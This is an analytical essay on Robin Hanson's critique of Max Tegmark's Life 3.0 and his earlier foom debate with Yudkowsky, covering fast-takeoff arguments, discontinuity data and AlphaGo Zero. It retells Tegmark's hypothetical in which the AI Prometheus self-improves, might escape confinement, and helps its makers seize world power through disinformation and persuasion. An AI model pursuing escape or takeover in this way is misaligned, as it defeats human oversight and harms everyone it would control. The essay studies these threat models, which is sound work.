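# Robin Hanson's "Tegmark's Book of Foom": a critique of Life 3.0 and its fast-takeoff scenario

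## What fast takeoff does Life 3.0 describe?

*Life 3.0* is a 2017 book by Max Tegmark about how artificial intelligence may change the future of life on Earth and beyond. Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, a study of a society of emulated human minds, reviewed *Life 3.0* that year on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Hanson criticizes what he takes to be the book's core scenario, in which a small project's AI rewrites its own software and far surpasses people within days, and its makers go on to rule the world.

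The title Life 3.0 refers to Tegmark's division of life into three stages, based on how much of themselves living things can design. He defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. In his terms, an organism's hardware is its body, and its software is the algorithms and knowledge it uses to process information from its senses and decide how to act.

- Life 1.0, the biological stage, evolves both. A bacterium swims toward sugar because its DNA contains the procedure, and the procedure does not change during its lifetime.
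- Life 2.0, the cultural stage, evolves its hardware but designs much of its software. Humans acquire language and professions by learning. Tegmark puts the capacity of human DNA at about a gigabyte and that of the brain's synapses at roughly 100 terabytes, so no infant could be born with an adult's knowledge.
- Life 3.0, the technological stage, would design its hardware as well. It does not yet exist on Earth. Tegmark reports that many AI researchers think it may arrive during the coming century.

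By these definitions, new hardware separates the third stage from the second. In the book's opening story, though, software changes within hours, and better hardware comes only over two years.

### The Omega Team

Life 3.0 tells a fictional story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, and an AI they nickname Prometheus. Prometheus lags far behind people in many areas, including social skills, but the team has concentrated on making it very good at programming AI systems. They expect this skill to let it improve itself and then learn every other useful skill on its own. Prometheus runs on a custom-built cluster that fills a vast room. It has no internet connection, but it can learn from a local copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter and much of Facebook.

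| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Launch. Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at programming AI systems, but fast enough to put in the equivalent of thousands of person-years. |
| Friday, 10 a.m. | Version 2.0, its first redesign of itself, is slightly better but still subhuman. |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks. |
| Friday, nightfall | Version 10.0 begins to earn money from small online tasks. |
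| Sunday night | The team watches the first animated film that Prometheus has made. |
| The next Friday | A streaming site opens with three series. |
| Three months | The site takes in over $100 million a day. |
| Within a year | The team runs free news channels all over the world. |
| About two years | Its engineers produce better computer hardware than anyone else has, and the news channels turn from winning trust to persuasion. |
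| Later, with no date | Parties with the team's slogans win elections in country after country, and an alliance of its companies takes over the work of governments. |

The online tasks come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small jobs such as transcribing audio or labelling images. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably well. For each one, it writes a narrow program that the team runs on rented cloud computers. Every dollar spent on computing brings in more than two dollars, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. The team stops at about a million dollars a day because earning more would draw attention.

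Films come next because they are lucrative, purely digital and safe to release. Computer games would pay well too, but they would require running complicated code from Prometheus on customers' machines, and Prometheus might escape that way. The later steps use little force. Prometheus writes research reports, human engineers turn them into products, and shell companies sell the products. The profits pay for news, schooling and local jobs, which win over voters. In a footnote, Tegmark says he assumed the economy and technology of the day for simplicity, although most researchers guessed that human-level AI was at least decades away.

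Hanson's summary matches the book on the first hours, when Prometheus goes through four redesigns between nine and two o'clock, but differs on hardware and on the length of the takeover. Hanson writes that Prometheus learns the online tasks without vast amounts of hardware or large datasets of earlier performance on such tasks. But in his fourth chapter, Tegmark attributes the speed to "vast amounts of hardware" that made up for poor software at the start. He calls this a *hardware overhang*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for computing power already in place that better software can exploit at once. He adds a *content overhang*, the stock of internet data that Prometheus can use as soon as it is clever enough. Hanson's narrower claim about data is consistent with the story, which mentions a general copy of the web but no records of people doing these particular tasks.

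Hanson also writes that Prometheus takes over news, education, opinion and then the world in "the next few months". In the book, the persuasion phase begins about two years after launch, and Tegmark later writes that the Omegas took many years to finish. Prometheus gains its abilities in days, but turning them into power takes years, largely because the team insists on keeping it confined.

### The tipping point

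Tegmark uses an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec to explain why machines might improve suddenly after decades of gradual progress. Human abilities form a landscape in which height represents how hard each is for computers, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction on the peaks. Computer performance is a sea that slowly rises over them. The critical level is the one at which machines can do AI design. Until then people improve the machines, but afterward the rise "can be driven by machines improving machines", potentially much faster. Hanson quotes this sentence with an ellipsis that omits "can be", which turns a possibility into a prediction.

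Tegmark then proposes that the ability to design AI is also the threshold for what he calls universal intelligence. Alan Turing proved that any computer with a minimum set of operations can, given enough time and memory, do whatever any other computer can do. By analogy, an AI that can design AI could, given enough time and resources, make itself as good as any other intelligent entity at reaching any goal. Tegmark offers this extension to intelligence only as a way he likes to think about it, not as a theorem. The story relies heavily on it to explain how Prometheus gets from programming to film-making.

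The underlying idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's machine excels at every intellectual activity from the start, whereas Prometheus needs only to be skilled at AI design. Good's passage, which Tegmark quotes in full, gives no timetable and does not confine the explosion to a single project.

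For the speed, Tegmark uses two quantities from Bostrom. *Optimization power* is the amount of good-quality effort that goes into making an AI smarter, and *recalcitrance* is the difficulty of making progress. More effort speeds progress up and more difficulty slows it down. Under recursive self-improvement, where AI does the work of improving AI, the effort grows with the AI's own ability. If recalcitrance stays roughly constant, ability *I* then grows at a rate proportional to its present level:

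dI/dt = kI, so that I(t) = I(0)e^(kt)

Ability doubles every (ln 2)/k units of time, so the equation fits either a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on k. A quantity that doubles every eight hours grows about two-million-fold in a week, while one that doubles every year takes 21 years to grow as much.

Tegmark names several factors that would set the pace of takeoff. New software can take seconds or hours to write, while new hardware may take months or years to build, so a takeoff in days needs a large hardware overhang. He leaves open whether recalcitrance would rise or fall as AI passes the human level. Cost also matters, because the ability to design AI is not enough to start the explosion. If the first human-level AI cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work, its owners would keep paying people to improve it, and self-improvement would begin only after the price had dropped far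 below a programmer's wage.

### Foom and the number of powers

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Tegmark calls it fast when going from subhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence takes "a matter of days, not decades". He calls an outcome *unipolar* if a single entity controls Earth and *multipolar* if power stays divided among several entities.

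*Foom* is a narrower idea than fast takeoff. Hanson defined it in August 2017 as a local intelligence explosion, in which one initially small system quickly becomes vastly more powerful than the rest of the world put together. In his typical case, a team and its AI begin with tiny resources and abilities by global standards. They find a big innovation in the system's architecture, and the improved system helps them find several more. Alternatively, the system passes some natural threshold beyond which a larger system has abilities out of proportion to its size. Other teams improve much less in the meantime. The system eventually outperforms the whole world at some key task, either innovating or taking resources from others while guarding its own, and uses that advantage to gain control, all within hours to months.

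The definition requires a small start, great speed and a lead over everyone else combined, but a forecast can include some of these without the rest. If a dozen firms built systems better than any human expert in the same year, very capable AI would have arrived soon and suddenly, but no firm would outmatch all the others combined. If machine workers made the whole economy double every month, and the gains spread through trade and copying, growth would be explosive without being local. A small company might leap ahead in a weekend and lose its lead once rivals had copied the method. A huge state programme might come to dominate the world over thirty years, without the small start or the speed. Hanson likewise says that believing machines will soon be much smarter than people, or that a world of smart machines will grow far faster than today's, is not the same as believing in foom.

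The Omega story has the small start, the speed and the lead, but the takeover takes longer than the months Hanson allows. Tegmark thinks an AI that escaped its makers' control could take over faster than they would. Following Bostrom and others, he also explains that a fast takeoff tends to produce a single winner because the leader gains a decisive advantage before anyone can copy the technology. In a slow takeoff, other companies would also have software that did Mechanical Turk tasks, so competition would push the price of those tasks to almost nothing and the Omegas would never earn the windfall that financed them.

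### How firmly Tegmark holds the scenario

Tegmark places the story at the most rapid and dramatic end of a range of scenarios. He says he explores such cases "not because they're necessarily the most likely", but because people should understand a dangerous possibility unless they can convince themselves that it is extremely unlikely. He reports major controversy over both fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome, with well-known researchers on each side, and concludes that "we simply don't know yet". Hanson omits that sentence when he quotes the passage, though his review quotes a later one in which Tegmark recommends humility.

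Much of the rest of the chapter concerns slower and multipolar futures. Tegmark observes that cells, people, companies and nations both compete and cooperate in hierarchies, and that better transport and communication have tended to extend coordination over larger distances. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, might continue that trend. But physics limits central control. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, so a planet-sized AI could have global thoughts only about as fast as a person thinks. For a small AI that performs a billion operations a second, waiting for the larger AI's permission would be like waiting for letters to cross the Atlantic by sailing ship. Tegmark leaves open whether superintelligence would lead to more central authority or more individual freedom. He also discusses cyborgs and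 uploads, citing Hanson's book on uploads, and the next chapter includes a future in which many superintelligences coexist under property rights.

Readers differ on how central the fast scenario is to the book. Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, a 2017 review by the science journalist Dan Falk, covers robot judges, weapons, jobs, the range of long-term futures and consciousness, but never mentions the Omega Team. Falk takes the book's key message to be that we need to give advanced AI goals that match human ones. The book's structure supports Hanson's emphasis on the fast scenario, since the Omega Team story opens the book and the fourth chapter returns to it at length.

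Falk and Hanson agree that Tegmark ends up at the problem of goal alignment, which means getting machines to learn, adopt and retain human goals. Retention is the hard part for a self-improving system, because its goals might change as it grows more intelligent, much as people abandon their childhood goals. In a passage Hanson quotes, Tegmark admits that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is certain to keep human-friendly goals, or whether it is possible.

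The other problem is which goals to choose, and who should choose them. Tegmark does not expect intelligence alone to settle this, since he finds Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* plausible, which holds that a system's final goals can be independent of how intelligent it is. He distils the preferences of many thinkers into four principles: more positive experience and less suffering, diversity, autonomy, and compatibility with what most people today would regard as a happy future. He runs into difficulties when he tries to define each one exactly. He thinks some simple rules can be adopted sooner, such as programming airliners so that they cannot be flown into mountains. But he wants both alignment and the choice of goals solved before anyone develops superintelligence, because an AI that gained control first would settle these questions itself, probably in a way that left no place for humans.

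## What does Hanson object to, and do his objections hold?

In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Hanson first objects that *Life 3.0* contains little about the subject of its title, life that designs its own hardware, and much about software that rewrites itself. He is right about the proportions. Tegmark gives only a couple of paragraphs to the better computers that Prometheus designs. Human engineers have to test and master the designs, because the team fears an escape and will not let Prometheus run robotic factories.

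The mismatch with the title does not make the scenario less likely. But if the hardware stays the same during the first days, all of the gain has to come from better programs. The scenario therefore requires that much better AI designs exist and that one system can find several of them in a row.

### General ability before particular skills

Hanson thinks Tegmark expects this. In his view, Tegmark, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist Hanson had debated years earlier, all believe that there is a simple, general software architecture yet to be discovered. A computer running it could quickly raise its abstract "intelligence" without getting directly better at most particular tasks. Once it was smart enough, it would need only modest data and hardware to learn any task it chose. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) had already recorded his reasons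 for doubting a "hard takeoff", another name for a fast one.

The book supports part of Hanson's reading, since Prometheus starts out specialized in programming AI systems and acquires most other skills later. It offers less evidence for the part about a simple architecture. Hanson quotes a sentence in which Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build human-level thinking machines than the one evolution found. The sentence comes from a comparison with uploads, which are computer copies of human minds. Evolution had to produce brains that assemble, repair and reproduce themselves on little energy, but engineers don't face those constraints. Tegmark adds that aviation did not start with mechanical birds, which engineers managed to build only in 2011. A machine can be simpler than a brain and still have many parts, as an airliner does. Tegmark does not claim in this passage that one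 master algorithm exists, or that anyone could find it quickly.

Prometheus also learns more like a student than Hanson suggests. On Sunday morning it is still bad at making films, as Tegmark says the director James Cameron was at birth. By then it has read all of Wikipedia and a few million books. It watches a few hundred films, at about a minute each, before it becomes good at predicting their reviews. None of this is the kind of task data Hanson has in mind, but it is a large amount of data.

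Hanson offers human education as a counterexample. If people learned the way he says Tegmark's AI does, they would spend their early years becoming smart in general, then apply that intelligence to one useful skill after another. Students instead mostly learn specific skills and transfer them badly. Even with strong incentives, they struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. Hanson concludes that Tegmark foresees an AI far better than people at generalizing.

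The analogy is a good reason not to assume that skill at AI design would carry over to everything else. It is weaker evidence about the limits of machines, because students cannot rewrite the way their brains learn, copy a skill from a classmate's brain or read a million books in a day. A reader of the review also pointed out that geography lessons do not teach anyone chemistry, yet the same mind can learn both. So a mind can have a general ability to learn even when learning one subject does little for another, and a self-improving AI would be working on that general ability.

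Another reader defended Hanson with a parody of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In the parody, an "ultraproductive factory" can make any economic good. Factories themselves consist of economic goods, so the first could make a second, the two could make two more, and the owner would soon take over the world. The logic is valid, but industry does not work that way. A factory that made everything for itself could not compete with an economy of specialized factories that supply one another. Self-improvement still happens in such an economy, but the world improves as a whole. The same reader pointed out that the dispute depends on whether intelligence is a fairly simple process that a single algorithm can capture. If it is, one project could probably keep the gains to itself, and the fears about foom would be correct. Hanson's view requires AI to be an amalgam of many specialized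 systems and small improvements.

### Gradual progress and early precautions

Even a general learner might arrive slowly. Hanson observes that technology has mostly advanced without huge leaps and teams have usually had only modest leads over one another, so it has made sense to wait for a concrete problem before working to prevent others like it. Tegmark agrees about the past. He describes AI progress as fairly steady and says people have kept technology beneficial by learning from mistakes, as when they invented seat belts after repeated car crashes. But he thinks this approach fails once a single accident, perhaps an accidental nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could outweigh all of a technology's benefits. Safety research then has to come before the first accident, which he says is why society invests more in nuclear reactor safety than in mousetrap safety.

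Hanson doubts that there is any general trend toward needing more precaution. He calls nuclear power a particularly bad example, because excessive precautionary regulation has arguably killed it. This objection is about the harm from excessive precaution and does not refute Tegmark's principle, since people cannot learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. But people can learn from most accidents. Tegmark discusses the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a warning light showed operators only that a signal had been sent to close a valve, and they did not realize that the valve had stuck open. The cleanup cost about a billion dollars, and the accident report listed confusion over the display among the causes. Tegmark also reports that deaths in US industrial accidents fell from about 14,000 in 1970 to 4,821 in 2014.

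Hanson argues that Tegmark's level of concern is justified only if AI is a huge outlier that could kill everyone the first time anything goes wrong. This is true of the book's warnings about superintelligence, but not of its chapter on nearer risks. That chapter discusses failures such as the one at Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes after it deployed unverified trading software, and the case for checking such software in advance does not depend on foom.

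Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends to measure how gradual progress has been. Ten events each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more clearly added between ten and a hundred years. For example, explosives had gone from roughly half as effective as TNT to twice as effective over about a thousand years, but the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

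These figures probably overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2015), the research group behind the study, says it largely investigated cases that looked likely to be discontinuous, so its data give only a loose upper bound. *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, assumes that a third of them would survive closer study, and arrives at 4 in 50, which it says is probably still too high. Hanson is therefore right about what usually happens, but jumps are common enough that history alone cannot rule one out for AI.

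The individual cases are more informative than the count. Planes became faster year by year, but they set no speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly the whole distance without stopping. That plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. An AI whose skills improved smoothly might likewise produce a sudden change once it could do AI research unaided.

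But a jump on one measure need not give anyone power over rivals. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, from the same year, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and worked for only about a month. Nuclear weapons did bring power, but Grace estimates that the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than a small team could afford. Hanson has compared foom to a scenario in which the first team with an atomic bomb also had the resources to take over the world with it.

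The closest precedent Hanson can find is the human species. Our ancestors acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy behaviour, which let them accumulate culture and technology. Those abilities did not appear suddenly, and humans took roughly a million years to take over the world. The precedent supports Hanson's doubts about a single winner, because a whole species took over, not a single band. It is a poor guide to speed, because human culture passes from one slow-learning generation to the next, while Prometheus does the equivalent of thousands of person-years of work almost at once. Even a takeover that lasts many thousands of years can be too fast for those it displaces. Tegmark mentions that things might have turned out well for the Neanderthals if *Homo sapiens* had given them another 100,000 years to evolve.

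### Hanson's summary of Tegmark's case

Hanson thinks a 350-page book should argue in detail for such an unusual prediction. He finds five arguments in it:

- *A mind design much better than the human one is relatively simple and easy to find.* Hanson gives Tegmark's suspicion little weight, because people have not usually seen this in related systems.
- *A team that discovered a much faster way to grow, and hid it from its rivals, could stay ahead of them for good.* Hanson accepts this, but replies that it reveals little about how likely a team is to find one.
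- *Coordination has grown over ever larger distances through history.* Hanson replies that a slow trend hardly implies that one AI will quickly arise and take over the world.
- *A world of several AIs would tend to become a world of one.* Hanson sees this as another suspicion without support from related systems.
- *Those who disagree should admit that they cannot be very confident.* Hanson gives no separate answer.

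A made-up example can test the argument about secrecy. Suppose that a team and its rivals start with equal ability, and that the team doubles its ability every week while each rival doubles every year. After 13 weeks the team has grown 2^13 = 8,192-fold and each rival 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19-fold, so the team is almost 7,000 times ahead of each rival. Suppose instead that the method leaks after two weeks and the rivals adopt it at once. By then the team has grown fourfold and the rivals have hardly grown. Everyone doubles weekly from then on, so the team stays about four times ahead of each rival, but ten rivals together would outmatch it. A small project that started with a millionth of the ability of the rest of the world would need about 20 weeks of secret doubling to draw level.

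The conclusion follows from the premise, as Hanson says, so the scenario's plausibility depends on how likely the premise is. One team would have to find a method of very fast growth and go long enough without anyone else discovering, copying or stealing it. Tegmark recognizes that secrecy takes work. When the Omegas' media company succeeds, outsiders start to speculate that it has strong AI, and the team pays for a disinformation campaign.

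Hanson argues against stronger claims than Tegmark makes about coordination and about the instability of a world with several AIs. Tegmark describes the growth of coordination as a trend of several billion years, not as a reason to expect a quick takeover. He asks why a balance of power among superintelligences should last for millennia, and he suggests that rival groups of humans, each controlling a superintelligence, might start a war by striking first. But he also describes today's divided world as a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no party can do better by changing its strategy alone, and he thinks a world under a single government would probably be stable too.

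Tegmark asks for humility because, for each of his scenarios, he knows at least one respected AI researcher who takes it seriously. He gives no probability for foom, and a reader of the review objected that Hanson could not infer one from the number of pages the book gives it. These points answer a charge of overconfidence, but not Hanson's main complaint. Tegmark wants people to solve very hard problems before superintelligence arrives, and anyone deciding how much effort to put into them needs at least a rough idea of how likely a sudden arrival is.

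### Why foom matters to Hanson

Hanson had explained in August 2017 why so much depended on this one scenario, by comparing future AI systems to organizations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet none has destroyed the world. People keep them largely under control, mostly without approving their actions in advance or studying their motives in detail. An organization's creators have reason to stay in control, because they could otherwise lose their investment and face liability. Outsiders rely on law, competition, social norms and politics. They can accuse a rogue organization of breaking the law, stop dealing with it, or exclude it from political coalitions. Hanson admits that these methods sometimes fail, as wars, revolutions and theft show, but he sees no clear reason why they should stop working when organizations use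 AI.

Foom would be a reason to work on AI risk early, because a system more powerful than the rest of the world combined might be impossible to restrain. Safety would then depend on the system's initial design, and people would have to work on it before they saw any danger. Hanson concludes that if foom is unlikely, early work is worth much less to society. The only other main reason he sees for it is an ambition to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one. Every generation so far has lost control of the world to its successors, and he is not convinced that this is a problem worth solving.

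One weakness of the comparison is that existing organizations depend on people, who can refuse orders, resign or report crimes. An organization of AI systems might lack these internal checks, leaving only outside pressure to restrain it.

A reader of the review questioned Hanson's argument that in a multipolar world each superintelligence would have only a small fraction of the world's power, so the rest of the world would limit the damage if one escaped control. The reader said this depends on the balance between attack and defence. Either the other AIs must be able to block every method of total destruction, or the threat of retaliation must deter every AI from using one. The reader doubted both, since there are more ways to destroy a complex system such as the human body than to protect it. Hanson answered that he was assuming that one small part of the world cannot destroy the whole,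 as has usually been true in history. He added that an author whose argument relies on rejecting such a common assumption should say so. Tegmark comes close to doing this when he discusses nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If a few actors could cause a disaster on that scale, dividing power among many AIs might increase the number able to cause one.

### Reasons for urgency without foom

*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* is a LessWrong post that its author drafted in August 2017 in response to Hanson and published later. It gives four reasons for early work on alignment that would hold even if the gains from AI spread widely:

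- People's property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AIs.
- Aligned values and protection against later drift probably make an AI more expensive to design and run, so aligned AIs might never catch up with unaligned ones that came first.
- AIs might gain control of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones.
- Superintelligent AIs could use propaganda or philosophical arguments to change people's values, even while their property remained legally secure.

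Tegmark has some of the same worries. When he considers a future in which many superintelligences coexist under property rights, he asks why machines that do not need humans should respect human property. He imagines AIs persuading people to sell their land, and he suggests that falling birth rates could drive humans extinct in a few millennia. His case for aligning AI with human goals therefore does not depend only on foom.

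In the discussion of the post, Hanson replied that without foom there would be warning signs, and that people who waited for them would have more resources, better tools and a better understanding of the problem. He doubted that solving hard philosophical problems would help much, and expected more from work on concrete systems once their form was clear. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he also argues that people will know more later and that resources spent now can't be used for other things. He accepted that a few people should track the problem so they could alert everyone else.

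Hanson's confidence came partly from his view that human-level AI was not remotely close. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had estimated about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and about a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these predictions crazy and extreme, and said he would happily bet against them.

Others in the discussion doubted that later spending could make up for lost time. One compared alignment to discovering general relativity, saying that 50 mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that 50 Einsteins would not have been 50 times as fast. Another argued that if foom had a 50% chance, and visible problems would attract ten times as much funding in a world without it, today's funders should concentrate on the foom scenario.

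A small chance of a vast loss can also justify work now. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of foom is 1 in 100 and that early work would lower the risk of human extinction in that event by one percentage point. The work would then reduce the total risk by 1 in 10,000, which would save 800,000 lives on average in a population of eight billion. But this result depends as much on how effective early work is as on how likely foom is. If people can do little useful safety work before they see the relevant systems, as Hanson believes, the benefit could be close to zero.

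### Side points

Hanson ends the review with four shorter disagreements. Tegmark is proud of an open letter against autonomous weapons signed by over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, but Hanson thinks its arguments apply to offensive military technology in general, which governments rarely ban. Tegmark writes that human feelings now have authority over genes, with birth control as an example, and Hanson replies that evolution will continue and may select against people who rebel in this way. Tegmark favours a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, but Hanson asks which level of government would pay it and whether that government would have access to enough of the world's valuable assets. Finally, Tegmark wonders whether people could trust AIs that seemed like worthy descendants, since they might only be pretending to share human values, and Hanson jokes that his own children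 have never proved their loyalty to his values either.

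## How does the review continue Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky?

Most of Hanson's objections to *Life 3.0* come from an argument he began with Eliezer Yudkowsky nine years earlier. At the time, Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Hanson and worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build a self-improving AI. The two argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In 2013 the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected the posts, a transcript of the live debate and a technical report by Yudkowsky in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

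Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in AI development, and by fast he meant weeks or hours. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else, and it could soon produce technology that would take people decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. His main reason was recursive self-improvement. Hanson's later definition of foom is stricter, because it requires the AI to outmatch the rest of the world combined.

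### Local or global growth

Both men thought that an economy with machine intelligence would grow much faster than today's. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve much faster than everyone else, perhaps on a computer in somebody's basement. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the rest of the economy to improve together, since none could do all the work alone.

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext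 and video conferencing. But these tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines how far a leader gets ahead. Hanson listed factors that widen the gap between competitors, such as early wins that help secure later ones, or a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed factors that narrow it, such as firms needing one another's products, sharing standards or leaking information. Yudkowsky accepted all of these and added *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools left his team's minds unchanged, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system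 doing the rewriting. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about self-improving AI, though it shows that a long head start in a powerful technology can bring little advantage.

The review repeats Hanson's conclusion from the debate that teams have usually had only modest leads, but it leaves out the story of UberTool and Engelbart and the list of factors.

### Architecture, content and insight

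The two men also disagreed about whether a mind's power comes mainly from its *architecture* (its general design) or its *content* (the knowledge, data and specific skills it has accumulated). Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large, but he thought most of the difference was almost certainly in the algorithms, and that this difference let people outcompete animals with millions of years more practice. Hanson replied that the human advantage was a one-time gain that allowed culture to accumulate. He argued that if a group of people with better mental architecture lived in isolation in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of its vastly larger base of knowledge.

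Yudkowsky suggested that about ten deep insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that one or two might be enough. Hanson thought that insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much.

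How many insights it takes to build an AI is a separate question from how much its content matters. A few principles can explain how to steer a rocket, but a working rocket has many parts. Similarly, a simple learning program might need an enormous amount of human knowledge to be useful.

Hanson restates the dispute over architecture at length, attributing Yudkowsky's view to Tegmark and adding a new argument for the importance of content, based on how students learn. He treats the dispute over insights more generally, observing that technology rarely advances in huge leaps.

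### What AI projects can share

Yudkowsky thought that AI systems would find it hard to trade what they had learned. In 2008 researchers were using so many different designs that nobody could buy knowledge and plug it into a new system. Even two AIs with the same architecture would have trouble if each had formed its own concept of an apple, because they would in effect be thinking in different languages. He expected better algorithms to be hard to trade too. An AI could modify its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so its gains would stay local.

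Hanson regarded the variety as a sign of a young field. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, but most technologies eventually settle on a few standard designs. He expected AI to do the same, and thought that shared designs would make knowledge and improvements easier to pass on.

Hanson hardly makes this argument in the review, where he questions only whether a team is likely to find a much faster way to grow. The omission matters because easy sharing would make foom unlikely even if somebody did find one.

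### AlphaGo Zero

The debate resumed in October 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It used a single neural network and learned only by playing against itself, whereas earlier versions had used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and had learned partly from expert games. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialized AI chips, reached a superhuman level after three days of training, and was the strongest version yet.

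In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had thrown away the Go tactics that people had built up over centuries and obtained a better player. It had also pulled far ahead, although on Hanson's view it should have needed components from many other companies. In about two years, and without any recursive self-improvement, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did" and admitted that he would not have predicted this.

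Hanson replied that rapid progress in narrow tools had always been compatible with his view. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he praised AlphaGo Zero as another. But he said the foom debate was about whether one small system could beat the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Most software for broad tasks combines simple tools in very complex ways, and he thought the details of such software matter more than its architecture. He therefore expected the best evidence to come from the complexity of the most broadly capable systems.

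One reader thought Hanson conceded too little, because AlphaGo Zero not only added a tool but also improved by removing special-purpose parts. Another, who leaned towards Hanson, said either of two findings would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

Go is an unusually favourable case for learning without human knowledge. Both players see the whole board, the rules are exact and every game has a clear result, so a program can generate as much practice as it has time for. Nobody can simulate a business, a laboratory or an election that well. AlphaGo Zero's success is a counterexample to the claim that centuries of human skill always protect a field from rapid change. But it is much weaker evidence about fields where an AI has to gather data from the world, and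 no evidence about whether an advantage in one field would spread to others.

### Scoring the debate in 2023

In 2023 a reader of the debate's ebook compared its predictions with what had happened in the 15 years since the debate began. Using only the ebook reduced the temptation to pick out each man's best or worst forecasts. The reader mostly kept claims that Hanson or Yudkowsky had repeated and for which there was now strong evidence for or against, then asked whose view would have made the outcomes less surprising.

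| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Scorer's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Cyc knowledge base promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems share learned content? | With difficulty | Increasingly easily | Hanson |
| Do better algorithms spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
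| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |
| Do a few insights or a simple design suffice? | Yes | No | Unclear |

Cyc is a database of facts that people enter by hand in logical form. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing, because if someone replaced its English words with random symbols, little would remain except some simple mathematics. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Modern AI systems do not need it. The question of brain emulation mattered less, since both men had been very unsure about dates.

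On sharing, the scorer pointed out that much of the field had converged on one design, the transformer, and that improving it would help with speech, images and text. Developers could also adapt a language model to handle images, and sometimes combine two related networks by averaging their internal numbers. On computing power, Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose size was made possible by graphics chips. Over the next eight years, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months.

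The scorer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. The result could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on the weight given to each topic.

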